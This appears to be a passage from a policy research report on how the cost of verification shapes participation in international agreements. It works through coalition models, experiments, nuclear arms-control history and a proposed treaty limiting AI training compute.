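The stable membership is the smallest whole number k that meets this condition. Here k must be at least 5.5, so the agreement has six members, and each gets 6 − 5.5 = 0.5 points. If one left, the other five would get 5 − 5.5 = −0.5 each by continuing, so they would abandon the agreement and the state that left would get nothing. Each member therefore does better by staying. An outsider gets 6 points without doing anything and would get only 7 − 5.5 = 1.5 by joining, so it stays out.

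Now suppose an investment cuts the cost of verification to 0.5 points. Five members are enough, because each gets 5 − 4.5 = 0.5. A sixth member would get 1.5 by staying but 5 by leaving, since the other five would still gain by carrying on, so it leaves. At the higher cost, it stayed because the other five would have given up the agreement without it.

| Verification cost | Stable membership | Each member's gain | Each outsider's gain |
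|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | None | – | 0 |
| 5.5 | 10 | 0.5 | – |
| 3.5 | 8 | 0.5 | 8 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 0.5 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 5 |

The first cut in the table, from 6.5 to 5.5, raises membership from none to all ten. Restraint by all ten states is worth 10 points to each, but before this cut it cost each of them 10.5. Every later cut lowers membership. Whether a cut in verification costs adds members therefore depends on whether an agreement would have formed without it. Cutting the cost from 6.5 all the way to 0.5 would still leave five members, compared with none at the start.

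When the cost falls from 1.5 to 0.5, the remaining members' gain is unchanged, and each state that was already outside loses a point. The ten states' total rises from 27 to 27.5 points. If there were twenty states, their total would fall from 87 to 77.5, because more outsiders would lose.

### Paying for the audits

McEvoy and Stranlund (2006), in *Enforcing ‘Self-Enforcing’ International Environmental Agreements*, derive the verification cost instead of assuming it. Barrett had argued that the real obstacle to cooperation is getting states to join, and that those that joined would comply because the others would notice a cheat and abandon the agreement. McEvoy and Stranlund reply that this works only if countries can observe each other perfectly and at no cost.

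In their model, the members pay an independent body to audit them at random and fine cheats. A member that cheats saves c but loses the benefit of its own restraint, b, so with the values above it gains 3 points. To deter cheating, the expected fine must be at least that large. If the highest possible fine is 6 points, the body must audit each member with a probability of 50 percent. Each member then pays 1.5 points if an audit costs 3 points and 0.5 if it costs 1, which are the two verification costs in the example.

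A larger fine has the same effect as a cheaper audit. If the fine rises to 12 points and audits still cost 3, each member's payment drops to 0.75, and membership again falls from six to five.

McEvoy and Stranlund prove that when enforcement costs more, agreements form in fewer cases, but those that do form have at least as many members, and usually more. Inaccurate audits strengthen both effects. Suppose auditors wrongly accuse 5 percent of the obedient members they audit and miss 20 percent of violations. Each audit then deters a quarter less, so each member has to pay 2 points for enforcement instead of 1.5. The agreement now needs seven members. The formula for membership gives six, who would just break even, but it omits the fines that innocent members pay, which average 0.2 points here.

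The fines are the part of the model that applies least well to arms control. McEvoy and Stranlund had in mind the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, whose compliance committee could cut a violator's next emissions quota. A state caught training a forbidden AI model could refuse to pay.

The number of members also depends on how costs and benefits grow. A chapter from the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, sets out a version of Barrett's model in which countries choose how much pollution to cut and each further cut costs more than the last. With ten countries, three join. Total net benefits rise from 38,000 to 57,200, compared with 200,000 if all ten cooperated. In other versions, membership ranges from no countries to all of them.

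The reversal also occurs in the three-member version if one adds a verification cost. Each country gets 3,800 without an agreement, and each member gets 4,000 in an agreement of two or 4,600 in an agreement of three. If verification costs each member 300, two countries would be worse off than without an agreement, so an agreement needs three members. If it costs each member 100, two members are enough, and a third country does better by staying out.

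### What happened in experiments

McEvoy, Murphy and colleagues (2008), in *The Problem of Maintaining Compliance within Stable Coalitions*, tested the prediction on students in groups of ten. Each student could agree to contribute to a common benefit, and the agreement took effect only if enough of them did. The experimenters set the minimum at the number of members the theory predicts, which was three when enforcement was free and six when members paid for it. In the second case, members could still break their promise, but they had an 80 percent chance of being audited and fined 6 experimental dollars. The expected fine of 4.8 dollars exceeded the 4 dollars saved by cheating.

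| Version | Minimum membership | Rounds with an agreement | Average members when one formed | Members who complied | Average contributors per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free enforcement | 3 | 96% | 4.3 | All (automatic) | 4.1 |
| Members pay for enforcement | 6 | 54% | 6.7 | 68% | 2.5 |
| Dearer contributions, no cheating possible | 6 | 62% | 6.2 | All (automatic) | 3.8 |
| Members pay, and everyone must join | 10 | 88% | 10 | 71% | 6.3 |

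Agreements with paid enforcement had more members when they formed, though the higher minimum guaranteed much of that difference. They formed only about half the time. Counting rounds without an agreement as zero, average membership was 3.6 with paid enforcement and 4.1 with free enforcement. By that measure, the students participated more when enforcement was free, the opposite of the reversal.

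The version with more expensive contributions also had a minimum of six members but made cheating impossible, and its agreements failed almost as often. Much of the difficulty was therefore getting six people to join, rather than fear of cheating. McEvoy and colleagues suggest that a higher minimum makes staying out more tempting because an outsider then benefits from more people's contributions. People who stayed out of the paid agreements earned about 21 dollars, while members earned slightly less than the 8 dollars they would have had without an agreement. The theory also assumes that states can work out who joins, and the doubts that can stop two states from reaching an agreement multiply when six have to act together.

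Requiring everyone to join raised the success rate to 88 percent, since nobody could benefit by staying out. A treaty could use the same rule by taking effect only after every important state had ratified it. But governments can rewrite the rule, whereas the students could not change the minimum once the round began. If nine of the ten states in the example ratified and the tenth refused, each of the nine would gain 3.5 points by going ahead without it at a verification cost of 1.5. The tenth state can foresee this and hold out.

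Results differed again among Chilean fishers who share rights to a stretch of coast. In *The endogenous formation of common pool resource coalitions* (Chávez, Murphy and colleagues, 2023), the fishers could form groups, limit their catch and pay for monitoring, with government penalties for poachers. When monitoring was cheap, they often formed a group that included everyone. Groups tended to be smaller when monitoring was more expensive, though the difference was not statistically significant, and were significantly smaller with no monitoring. This also runs against the reversal, but the monitoring had a different purpose. It kept outsiders from taking the members' fish, so members could keep more of the benefit of their restraint.

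### Sharing an inspectorate

In the example so far, each member has the same verification cost no matter how many others join. Inspection costs could instead rise or fall as more states join, depending on who inspects whom.

Suppose each member inspects every other member itself, at a cost of 0.3 points per partner. Each state's inspections then cost 1.5 points in an agreement of six, where it has five partners, and 2.7 points in an agreement of ten. Now suppose the members instead set up a joint inspectorate with a fixed cost of 3 points, which they split equally, plus 0.3 points for each member it inspects.

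| Members | Each member's cost with separate inspections | Each member's cost with a joint inspectorate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 0.6 |

Two states would do better to inspect each other, while five or more save money by sharing an inspectorate. The members of the nuclear test-ban treaty, for example, jointly fund a worldwide monitoring network. But a shared inspectorate does not by itself attract outsiders, who pay nothing for inspections anyway. With these numbers, separate inspections support a stable agreement of six states, and a joint inspectorate supports one of five. Sharing can reduce membership for the same reason as other ways of making verification cheaper.

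Members may also have to monitor the states that stay out. MIRI expects this to discourage early joiners, because at first there are many outsiders to monitor and few members to share the cost. If there are ten states and monitoring each outsider costs 0.5 points, each member's share is 0.5 points when there are five members and less than 0.06 when there are nine. MIRI thinks small countries would be especially reluctant to join, since the cost is large relative to their economies and they have little intelligence capability. It suggests that the founders, including the United States and China, cover the early costs and that richer members help poorer ones pay.

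Security risks are harder to divide. Members have to trust the staff to keep secrets, as they would with any third-party inspector, and those secrets might reach more governments if more governments supply inspectors.

### Benefits for members only

The reversal depends on outsiders receiving the same benefits as members. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, explains which policies let members keep benefits from outsiders. A country can charge treaty partners a lower tariff than it charges everyone else, but it has only one stockpile of biological weapons, so reducing it benefits partners and outsiders alike. Restraint in AI training is similar, because a model that is never built can't threaten either group. Members who want to reward joining therefore have to add something they can withhold from outsiders, such as trade, chips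 or computing services.

Suppose each member gains an extra 0.6 points from trade and shared technology for every other member. If the agreement will go ahead without it, a state deciding whether to join now compares the cost, c + v, with 1 point of benefit from its own restraint plus 0.6 points for each existing member. The state benefits from joining once eight others are members if the verification cost is 1.5, or once six are if it is 0.5.

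Whether verification costs 0.5 or 1.5, an agreement can settle at four members, because four are enough to make it worthwhile and a fifth state still does better outside. It can also settle at all ten. Lowering the cost no longer reduces the smaller membership, and it makes full membership easier to reach. If seven states found the agreement together, the other three join when verification costs 0.5, but at 1.5 they stay out and the founders have an incentive to leave.

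Trade restrictions can also encourage states to join by putting non-members at a disadvantage, but they harm members too. A member that bans imports of AI services from a non-member loses those services, so it may stop enforcing the ban once that non-member is an important supplier.

### The 2025 superintelligence proposal

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a limit on AI training combined with strong incentives to join. They work at MIRI, which considers superintelligence built with today's methods likely to kill everyone, and they want a halt that could last for decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its first Executive Council, which could later admit other powerful states.

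The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would need approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, which the coalition would monitor, and could carry out smaller runs freely. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the limit. They set the limit low because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous system, and because algorithms keep improving. The coalition would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence or make the limit impossible to verify.

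An outsider in this situation can destroy the benefit of the members' restraint, not just enjoy it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused without wider enforcement, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

Suppose five states could build superintelligence, and restraint is worth 5 points to each if all five hold back but nothing if any of them doesn't. Each state still gives up 4 points by holding back. At a verification cost of 1.5 points, no state joins. At 0.5, all five can gain by joining, and none can leave and still enjoy the benefit. Lower verification costs can't shrink this agreement, because a smaller one would be worthless. The standard model fits better if each state's restraint reduces the danger a little, as it might if the worry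 were accidents or misuse of many different systems.

The proposal also makes staying out unattractive. MIRI wants members to have access to the coalition's supervised computing clusters for beneficial uses. Outsiders would get no advanced chips or equipment to make them, and members would ban imports of outsiders' AI services. Sanctions and visa bans could follow. If any state, member or not, appeared to be moving towards superintelligence, the coalition would escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and then to seizing or disabling the hardware.

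An outsider that can't obtain chips has to restrain itself anyway. In the example, it loses 4 points from restraint whether or not it joins, so joining adds only the 1.5-point verification cost. If supervised computing is worth 1 point to it, it still refuses, but it would join if the verification cost fell to 0.5 points. Lower verification costs therefore directly increase participation among such countries, since they can't avoid restraint by staying out.

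Denying advanced chips to outsiders is plausible at present because so few companies make them. NVIDIA designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the necessary lithography machines. MIRI therefore counts Taiwan and the Netherlands among the key participants. Each supplier that stayed out would give other outsiders a way around the controls, so the incentives to join would be weakest before those suppliers joined. MIRI also warns that research outside the coalition could reduce the number of chips needed for dangerous AI, though it expects that a state with few chips would need many years to erase the coalition's advantage.

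MIRI cites North Korea as one precedent for putting pressure on states outside an agreement. The severe sanctions that followed North Korea's departure from the NPT punished it but didn't bring it back. The case is therefore stronger evidence for MIRI's claim that outsiders can face serious consequences than for its hope that they will join. Threatening to sabotage a state's computers might also convince its government that it needs a deterrent of its own.

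Leaving would also be difficult. A withdrawing state would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters, and the coalition could still act against it afterwards. These terms protect the remaining members, but they may deter a government from signing if it wants to be able to leave. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist yet, and no government has tested whether its incentives would be enough.

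### Stricter limits and fewer members

Cheaper verification can also lead members to seek stricter limits. A low limit is harder to verify than a high one because fewer chips are needed to exceed it. About 3,900 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second at full speed, could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days, while a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take only about 390. If inspectors could find and check such small groups cheaply, members could enforce the stricter limit, but some states that had accepted the looser one might leave or never join.

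Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argue in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) that agreements tend to become deeper, with members cooperating more, if they start with few members rather than many. Gilligan illustrates their reasoning with eleven states that vote on one policy for all. Suppose the first state wants a limit of 1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the second wants 2 × 10²⁴, and so on up to 11 × 10²⁴. If all eleven join, the majority settles on the middle preference, 6 × 10²⁴. If only the five strictest join, they settle on 3 × 10²⁴. When verification is too crude to enforce a limit below 6 × 10²⁴, those five gain nothing by excluding the others. Once verification can enforce 3 × 10²⁴, excluding the others gets them that lower limit but leaves six states with no limit.

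Gilligan objects that the trade-off between the number of members and the depth of cooperation comes from requiring every member to adopt the same policy. The Kyoto Protocol set a different emissions target for each country, so admitting a reluctant country didn't force the others to relax theirs. When states in his model can negotiate separate policy levels, adding members need not make cooperation shallower, and the only effect of excluding countries is to lose their contributions.

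An AI agreement could use his solution more easily for some obligations than for others. Members might accept different limits on their total number of chips, or different dates for admitting inspectors. Different limits on the size of a training run would work less well, because a dangerous model is equally dangerous to other members wherever it is trained, and developers would move to the country with the highest limit. The trade-off is therefore likely to remain for limits on training runs, which matter most.

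Scher and colleagues avoid the vote by giving the Executive Council control of the agreement. New members wouldn't loosen the limit as long as the United States and China wanted to keep it, but governments may hesitate to join an agreement whose limits two rivals can change without them. Requiring consensus has a drawback too. The world's main trade agreement, GATT, and its successor, the World Trade Organization, make decisions this way, and Bearce and Eldredge find in *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* that both did less to promote trade among their members as membership grew.

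## What past arms-control agreements show

If cheaper verification leads states to join agreements, better detection should at some point have brought in states that had stayed out. The historical record is a poor test of this because governments design inspections for agreements they already want. A treaty may have thorough inspections and loyal members because those members shared an interest in restraint. Treaties that governments never signed, perhaps because inspection was too costly, have no inspection records to compare.

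Arms control can also improve relations between states, as well as depend on them. In *No Losers*, Perkovich recalls a Cold War jibe that states can agree on arms control only when relations are good enough to make it unnecessary. He answers that pursuing restraint can improve relations. Inspections under one treaty may therefore create some of the trust that leads to the next one.

Nuclear testing offers the best comparison, because detection improved greatly while the main proposal, a complete ban, stayed the same. Governments began discussing how to monitor a ban in 1958 and still had not brought one into force in 2026. Political relations also changed greatly over that period, so even this comparison cannot isolate the effect of better detection.

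### Three inspections or seven

In the summer of 1958, experts met in Geneva to study how to detect nuclear tests by sampling the air and by recording sound, seismic and electromagnetic waves. Underground tests were especially difficult to detect, according to the National Security Archive, because their tremors could be mistaken for earthquakes.

The United States responded with Project Vela Uniform, a large seismology research programme that its defence research agency ran from 1959. The programme paid for studies of how explosions and earthquakes differ and a network of about 120 standard seismographs around the world. The first results, in the summer of 1962, suggested that fewer Soviet earthquakes resembled explosions than American officials had assumed, so fewer inspections would be needed. The United States had once asked for about 20 inspections a year, and it reduced this to 10 and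 then to seven, as The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported in March 1963.

Investment in detection helped cut the American demand by almost two-thirds. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy in December 1962 that the end of the Cuban crisis had made a test ban easier to settle, and in January he made a concession of his own, agreeing to move two proposed automatic seismic stations to sites Kennedy preferred.

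The two sides still could not agree on how many inspections to allow. In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 22, among U.S.S.R., U.K., and U.S. Interlocutors*, the American side rejected two or three inspections and said on-site visits were necessary for political as well as scientific reasons. Jerome Wiesner, in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)*, told Kennedy that officials had considered falling back to five or six, but that nothing suggested the Soviet Union would accept. In Dresher's game with 12 suspicious tremors, five inspections would have given a cheater an expected gain of 0.29 points, compared with 0.55 for three inspections and 0.10 for seven. In April 1963, Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* reported a Western offer of 30 inspections over seven years. By then, Khrushchev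 was hinting that he might withdraw his own offer.

The expense of four more inspections a year would have been negligible for either superpower. Espionage was a more serious worry, and the numbers were also political. War on the Rocks describes each number as a government's judgment of how much uncertainty to accept, not a technical finding. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Kennedy's officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed. Wiesner also thought the Soviet Union might not want a ban at that time. If he was right, the two sides were further from an agreement than the gap between three and seven inspections suggested.

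The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could monitor without entering the other's territory. More than 100 states eventually joined. France and China refused, and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. They refused because they wanted to test, not because of verification costs, since the treaty would not have required them to admit inspectors.

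### Measuring explosions together

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, the explosive force of 150,000 tons of TNT. The United States did not ratify the treaty for 16 years, largely because officials doubted that seismographs could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough. Part of the difficulty was that the rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs more seismic energy than the rock beneath the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, so a formula based on American tests overestimated the size of Soviet explosions.

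In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site, in Nevada in August and at Semipalatinsk in September. The Americans favoured measuring with a cable in a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, so engineers can work out the size of the explosion from how fast the cable shortens. The experiment also gave seismologists two explosions of known size, which they could use to check measurements made from a distance.

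Two years later both governments ratified the treaty, with a new protocol that allowed on-site measurement of the largest tests. The new method was more intrusive than seismic monitoring from abroad and no cheaper. It persuaded doubters because it was more accurate and both militaries had seen what it involved. The experiment had less effect on testing, since the two governments had said they would observe the limit from 1976. Mikhail Gorbachev also wanted agreements by then, and had let a private group of American scientists install seismographs near Semipalatinsk in 1986.

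### A working network and a treaty not in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which opened for signature in September 1996, bans nuclear explosions of any size. To verify compliance, a worldwide network monitors for explosions and samples the air for radioactive traces, and inspectors could visit a suspicious site once the treaty is in force. The CTBTO, the Vienna organisation preparing for this verification, has been building the network since 1997.

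In a 2026 interview with Chernenko, *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»*, CTBTO head Robert Floyd said that more than 90 percent of the monitoring network's 337 planned stations and laboratories were ready. He said the network was designed to detect a 1,000-ton explosion anywhere in the world and can now detect one of 500 tons, a thirtieth the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Baker (2023) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the network also detected all six of North Korea's known tests.

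| Year | What verification could do | What states did |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | US officials thought underground tests below 5 kilotons could escape detection | Banned all tests except those underground |
| 1990 | Instruments on site could measure large underground tests | Ratified a limit of 150 kilotons |
| 1996 | Planned network would detect 1 kiloton anywhere | Opened a complete ban for signature |
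| 2026 | Network detects 0.5 kilotons anywhere | Have still not brought the ban into force |

These thresholds aren't strictly comparable, since hiding a test deliberately is different from escaping notice, but the improvement is large.

The CTBT cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it, and nine have not. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Korea Times, 2026) lists five that have signed (the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel) and three that have not (India, Pakistan and North Korea). Russia, the ninth, revoked its ratification in 2023. Tonga ratified the treaty in July 2026, bringing the totals to 188 signatures and 179 ratifications (Persico, 2026, *Tonga ratifies nuclear test ban treaty amid China missile debacle*).

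Most states signed before the network could have influenced them. Alnilin's *من سيكسر الصمت النووي؟* counts 71 signatures on the first day and 166 by 2002, along with 94 ratifications, when much of the network did not exist yet. Ratifications have nearly doubled since then, but many of the newer members, like Tonga, had no nuclear weapons programme to give up.

Cost is unlikely to be the reason the nine states stay out of the treaty. CTBTO's *The Organization* gives a budget of $139 million for 2026, or about $740,000 per signatory if shared equally. The total from 1997 to 2025 was about $3.1 billion (CTBTO, 2025). Signatories pay for the network whether or not they ratify, and the United States has helped to fund it throughout. Cheaper stations would therefore have almost no effect on whether a signatory ratifies.

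Russia has continued to support the monitoring network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty since revoking its ratification of the treaty to match the position of the United States. It completed the last of its 32 stations in December 2023, shortly after the revocation, and still sends the data to Vienna.

Better detection could matter more for very small tests. When the US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, opponents doubted that the verification system would work and that weapons would stay reliable without testing. Floyd concedes that the treaty's monitoring network will never detect explosions with yields close to zero. Checking a suspected test that small would require inspectors, and about 250 specialists rehearsed an inspection in Namibia in 2026. But a real inspection can't happen until the treaty is in force, and even then 30 of the 51 members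 of its executive council would have to approve it. So states that want more assurance before ratifying can't get it until they and the others have ratified. Trump has accused Russia and China of testing, which both deny.

### Satellites for SALT, inspectors for INF

Missile agreements began without inspectors and later used many. SALT I, the first US-Soviet limit on long-range nuclear missiles, relied only on what treaties call national technical means, chiefly satellites. Baker writes that the Soviet Union rejected inspections because it feared espionage. Satellites could count missile launchers but not the warheads each missile carried, so the 1972 agreement limited launchers but not warheads.

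Satellites made the agreement possible, but the interest in one came from concern about the cost of an arms race. Perkovich traces the talks to a secret letter of January 1967, in which President Johnson warned the Soviet premier that both countries faced "colossal costs" from building missile defences and the weapons to defeat them.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated a class of missiles and allowed inspections in both the United States and the Soviet Union. Each side declared where its missiles were, and inspectors mostly counted them and measured them with simple tools such as tape measures. At a few missile factories, about 30 monitors lived near the gates and checked everything leaving that was large enough to hold a banned missile.

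The Soviet Union accepted this arrangement even though it was much more expensive than satellites alone, so acceptance did not follow a fall in resource cost. The tape measures were old technology, but the sensor for checking missiles at the factory gate reduced what inspectors had to see. The complete ban also made their work easier, since any flight test at a forbidden range would be a violation that radar could detect.

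Political interest changed most. The United States first proposed eliminating the missiles in 1981, partly, Perkovich writes, to win support in Congress for new weapons. Six years later, Gorbachev's government unexpectedly agreed. It had already accepted inspections of large military exercises in a 1986 European agreement. Coe and Vaynman's account of the talks suggests that Soviet leaders had also stopped believing their military secrecy was worth protecting.

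The INF Treaty served as a trial for START I, the 1991 treaty that applied inspections to long-range missiles. Under START I, the parties still protected their most sensitive secret, the location of mobile forces in a crisis, by allowing either side to suspend nearly all verification while it dispersed its weapons.

Resource cost did influence the next treaty, New START, signed in 2010. Both Baker and his main source, the American chief negotiator Rose Gottemoeller, say the US military complained that inspections were expensive and disruptive. The negotiators reduced START's many kinds of inspection to two and dropped the permanent monitors at factories, which were expensive and not very useful. But they kept the exchange of missile flight-test data because some US senators insisted on it, although Gottemoeller thought it was no longer necessary for verification.

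States have also agreed to limits without any verification. The Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty of 2002 had no inspections of its own, though those under START I continued until 2009. American intelligence agencies said they couldn't confidently verify Russian compliance after that, but expected Russia to comply anyway because it could not afford a larger arsenal. The cost of inspection matters little when a limit only confirms what a government already plans.

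### New START loses its inspectors

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to Africanews' *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026). Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. In 2023 Russia also ended the required data exchanges, so verification had largely stopped by the time the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, as Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports.

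Both sides nevertheless appear to have kept roughly to the limits. CBS News' *Last arms control treaty limiting U.S., Russian nuclear weapons expires* cites a State Department estimate from January 2026 that Russia had not significantly exceeded them. Gottemoeller says in WHEE's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China* that American intelligence can judge this without inspectors. However, three years is a short time to build up an arsenal, and a government learns less about its rival with each year without inspections.

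The reasons American officials gave for not extending New START's limits had little to do with verification costs. They wanted a treaty that covered China as well as Russia's shorter-range weapons. China refused to negotiate because its arsenal is much smaller, and Russia wanted Britain and France included. Trump also complained of gross violations, so the loss of inspections may have made the treaty easier to abandon. But Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year, and the United States never formally replied.

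*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal between the US and Russia to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. In late September, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026) quoted the Kremlin's complaint that negotiations on a replacement had not begun. Better verification methods may matter more for that replacement than they did for New START, because a limit on shorter-range weapons would require inspectors to count warheads in storage, where satellites can't see them.

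### Scoring 31 agreements

Wan, Miars and colleagues, working with Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, asked in *Trust but Quantify* (September 2026) whether states design stronger verification for more dangerous weapons. They coded 31 agreements from the centre's database on six features: how many verification methods the treaty has, how much access inspectors get, whether the inspectors are independent, whether inspections happen automatically, what the treaty provides for satellites and similar means of monitoring, and how many phases of a weapon's life inspectors can check.

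A score from 0 to 100 combined the features. The number of methods and the depth of access each had a weight of 2.0, automatic triggers and coverage of the weapon's life each had 1.5, and the other two features had lower weights. An online tool lets readers change the weights and see how the ranking changes.

| Agreement | Verification score |
|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 |
| New START | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 |
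| 2015 nuclear deal with Iran | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |

Treaties on high-risk weapons scored an average of 13.97 points higher than treaties on low-risk ones. But START I and the Biological Weapons Convention, which both cover weapons that could kill millions, scored almost 40 points apart. Wan and colleagues attribute such gaps to politics. The United States and the Soviet Union had equal reason and ability to demand inspections of each other, whereas treaties with many members tend to have weaker verification even for equally dangerous weapons.

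They stress access depth and triggers because a treaty's methods are of little use if the host can keep inspectors away. A government that has begun to cheat will delay or refuse any inspection that needs its consent, so an automatic right of entry is most valuable when relations are worst. This is a good argument, but the scores don't test it, since they measure a treaty's provisions and not whether inspections caught or deterred cheating. New START, for example, has the second-highest score, although no on-site inspections took place in its last six years.

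The study is also preliminary. It came out of a two-day research sprint in April 2026, and its authors chose the weights. The Antarctic Treaty's low score looks odd because its members may send observers anywhere on the continent at any time. All 31 agreements in the study were reached, so it can't show whether cheaper verification would have saved others that failed.

### What Baker's review offers an AI agreement

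Baker's 2023 review covers the same nuclear history but focuses on how well verification worked. The strongest verification systems for missiles, test bans and nuclear energy had no known major failures, but they also faced few serious attempts to cheat, so the record is encouraging but limited. Weaker systems did fail. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) originally checked only the nuclear sites that states declared, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in buildings next to some of them. After the Gulf War exposed the programme, the agency negotiated an Additional Protocol that lets inspectors look beyond declared sites.

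Baker draws two lessons for limits on AI training. Governments should develop secure, affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets. They should also start with an incomplete system and strengthen it later, as the IAEA and the superpowers did. The system's rules have to allow for later changes. Each state had to accept the IAEA's Additional Protocol separately, and by 2023 many still had not.

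He thinks that, with enough preparation, verifying AI limits would be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already managed. He roughly estimates that direct inspections would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards, or less. The IAEA spent about $150 million on those safeguards in 2022. States also told their rivals where their nuclear bases were, so they might be willing to disclose the sites of data centres.

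Later work gives reasons for more caution. Inspecting a data centre with many uses would expose more secrets than inspecting a nuclear plant, and most of the privacy-preserving equipment that Baker called for still had no working prototype in August 2026. Wan and colleagues expect AI agreements to rely on reporting and triggered checks, with deep access only in selected cases. War on the Rocks adds that some nuclear treaties rested on both sides accepting parity, and that an AI race offers no such basis because one side might win it permanently.

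An AI agreement with a response window of a few months would also need faster verification than nuclear agreements do. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether there was undeclared nuclear material or activity in 60 of the 132 states with the Additional Protocol. The agency can tolerate such delays because nuclear programmes usually take years.

Baker describes a concern about participation among countries without nuclear weapons, which feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. The nuclear-weapon states volunteered to accept inspections at their own commercial plants, which reportedly did much to ease that fear. This made verification more expensive overall but shared the burden more fairly. The United States and China could make a similar offer to smaller countries.

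### Necessary, sufficient, helpful or irrelevant

None of these cases shows the effect of lower resource costs alone. When verification improved, it usually became more accurate or no longer required entering the other country. The judgments below are therefore about better verification in general, and those about the superpowers' motives are the least certain.

| Case | Role of better verification | Reason |
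|---|---|---|
| 1963 ban, for the superpowers | Probably necessary | They banned only tests they could monitor from outside |
| 1963 ban, for France and China | Irrelevant | They wanted to keep testing in the atmosphere |
| 150-kiloton limit | Helpful | Accurate measurement answered American doubts, at a higher cost |
| Complete test ban | Helpful, but not sufficient | The network works, and nine required states are still missing |
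| SALT I | Probably necessary | The Soviet Union would not admit inspectors |
| INF Treaty | Helpful | New sensors limited what inspectors saw, but Soviet policy had to change first |
| 2002 reductions treaty | Irrelevant | Both governments already planned the cuts |
| New START, when negotiated | Helpful | Simpler inspections met military complaints about cost |
| New START, when it expired | Mostly irrelevant | The dispute was over which countries and weapons to include |
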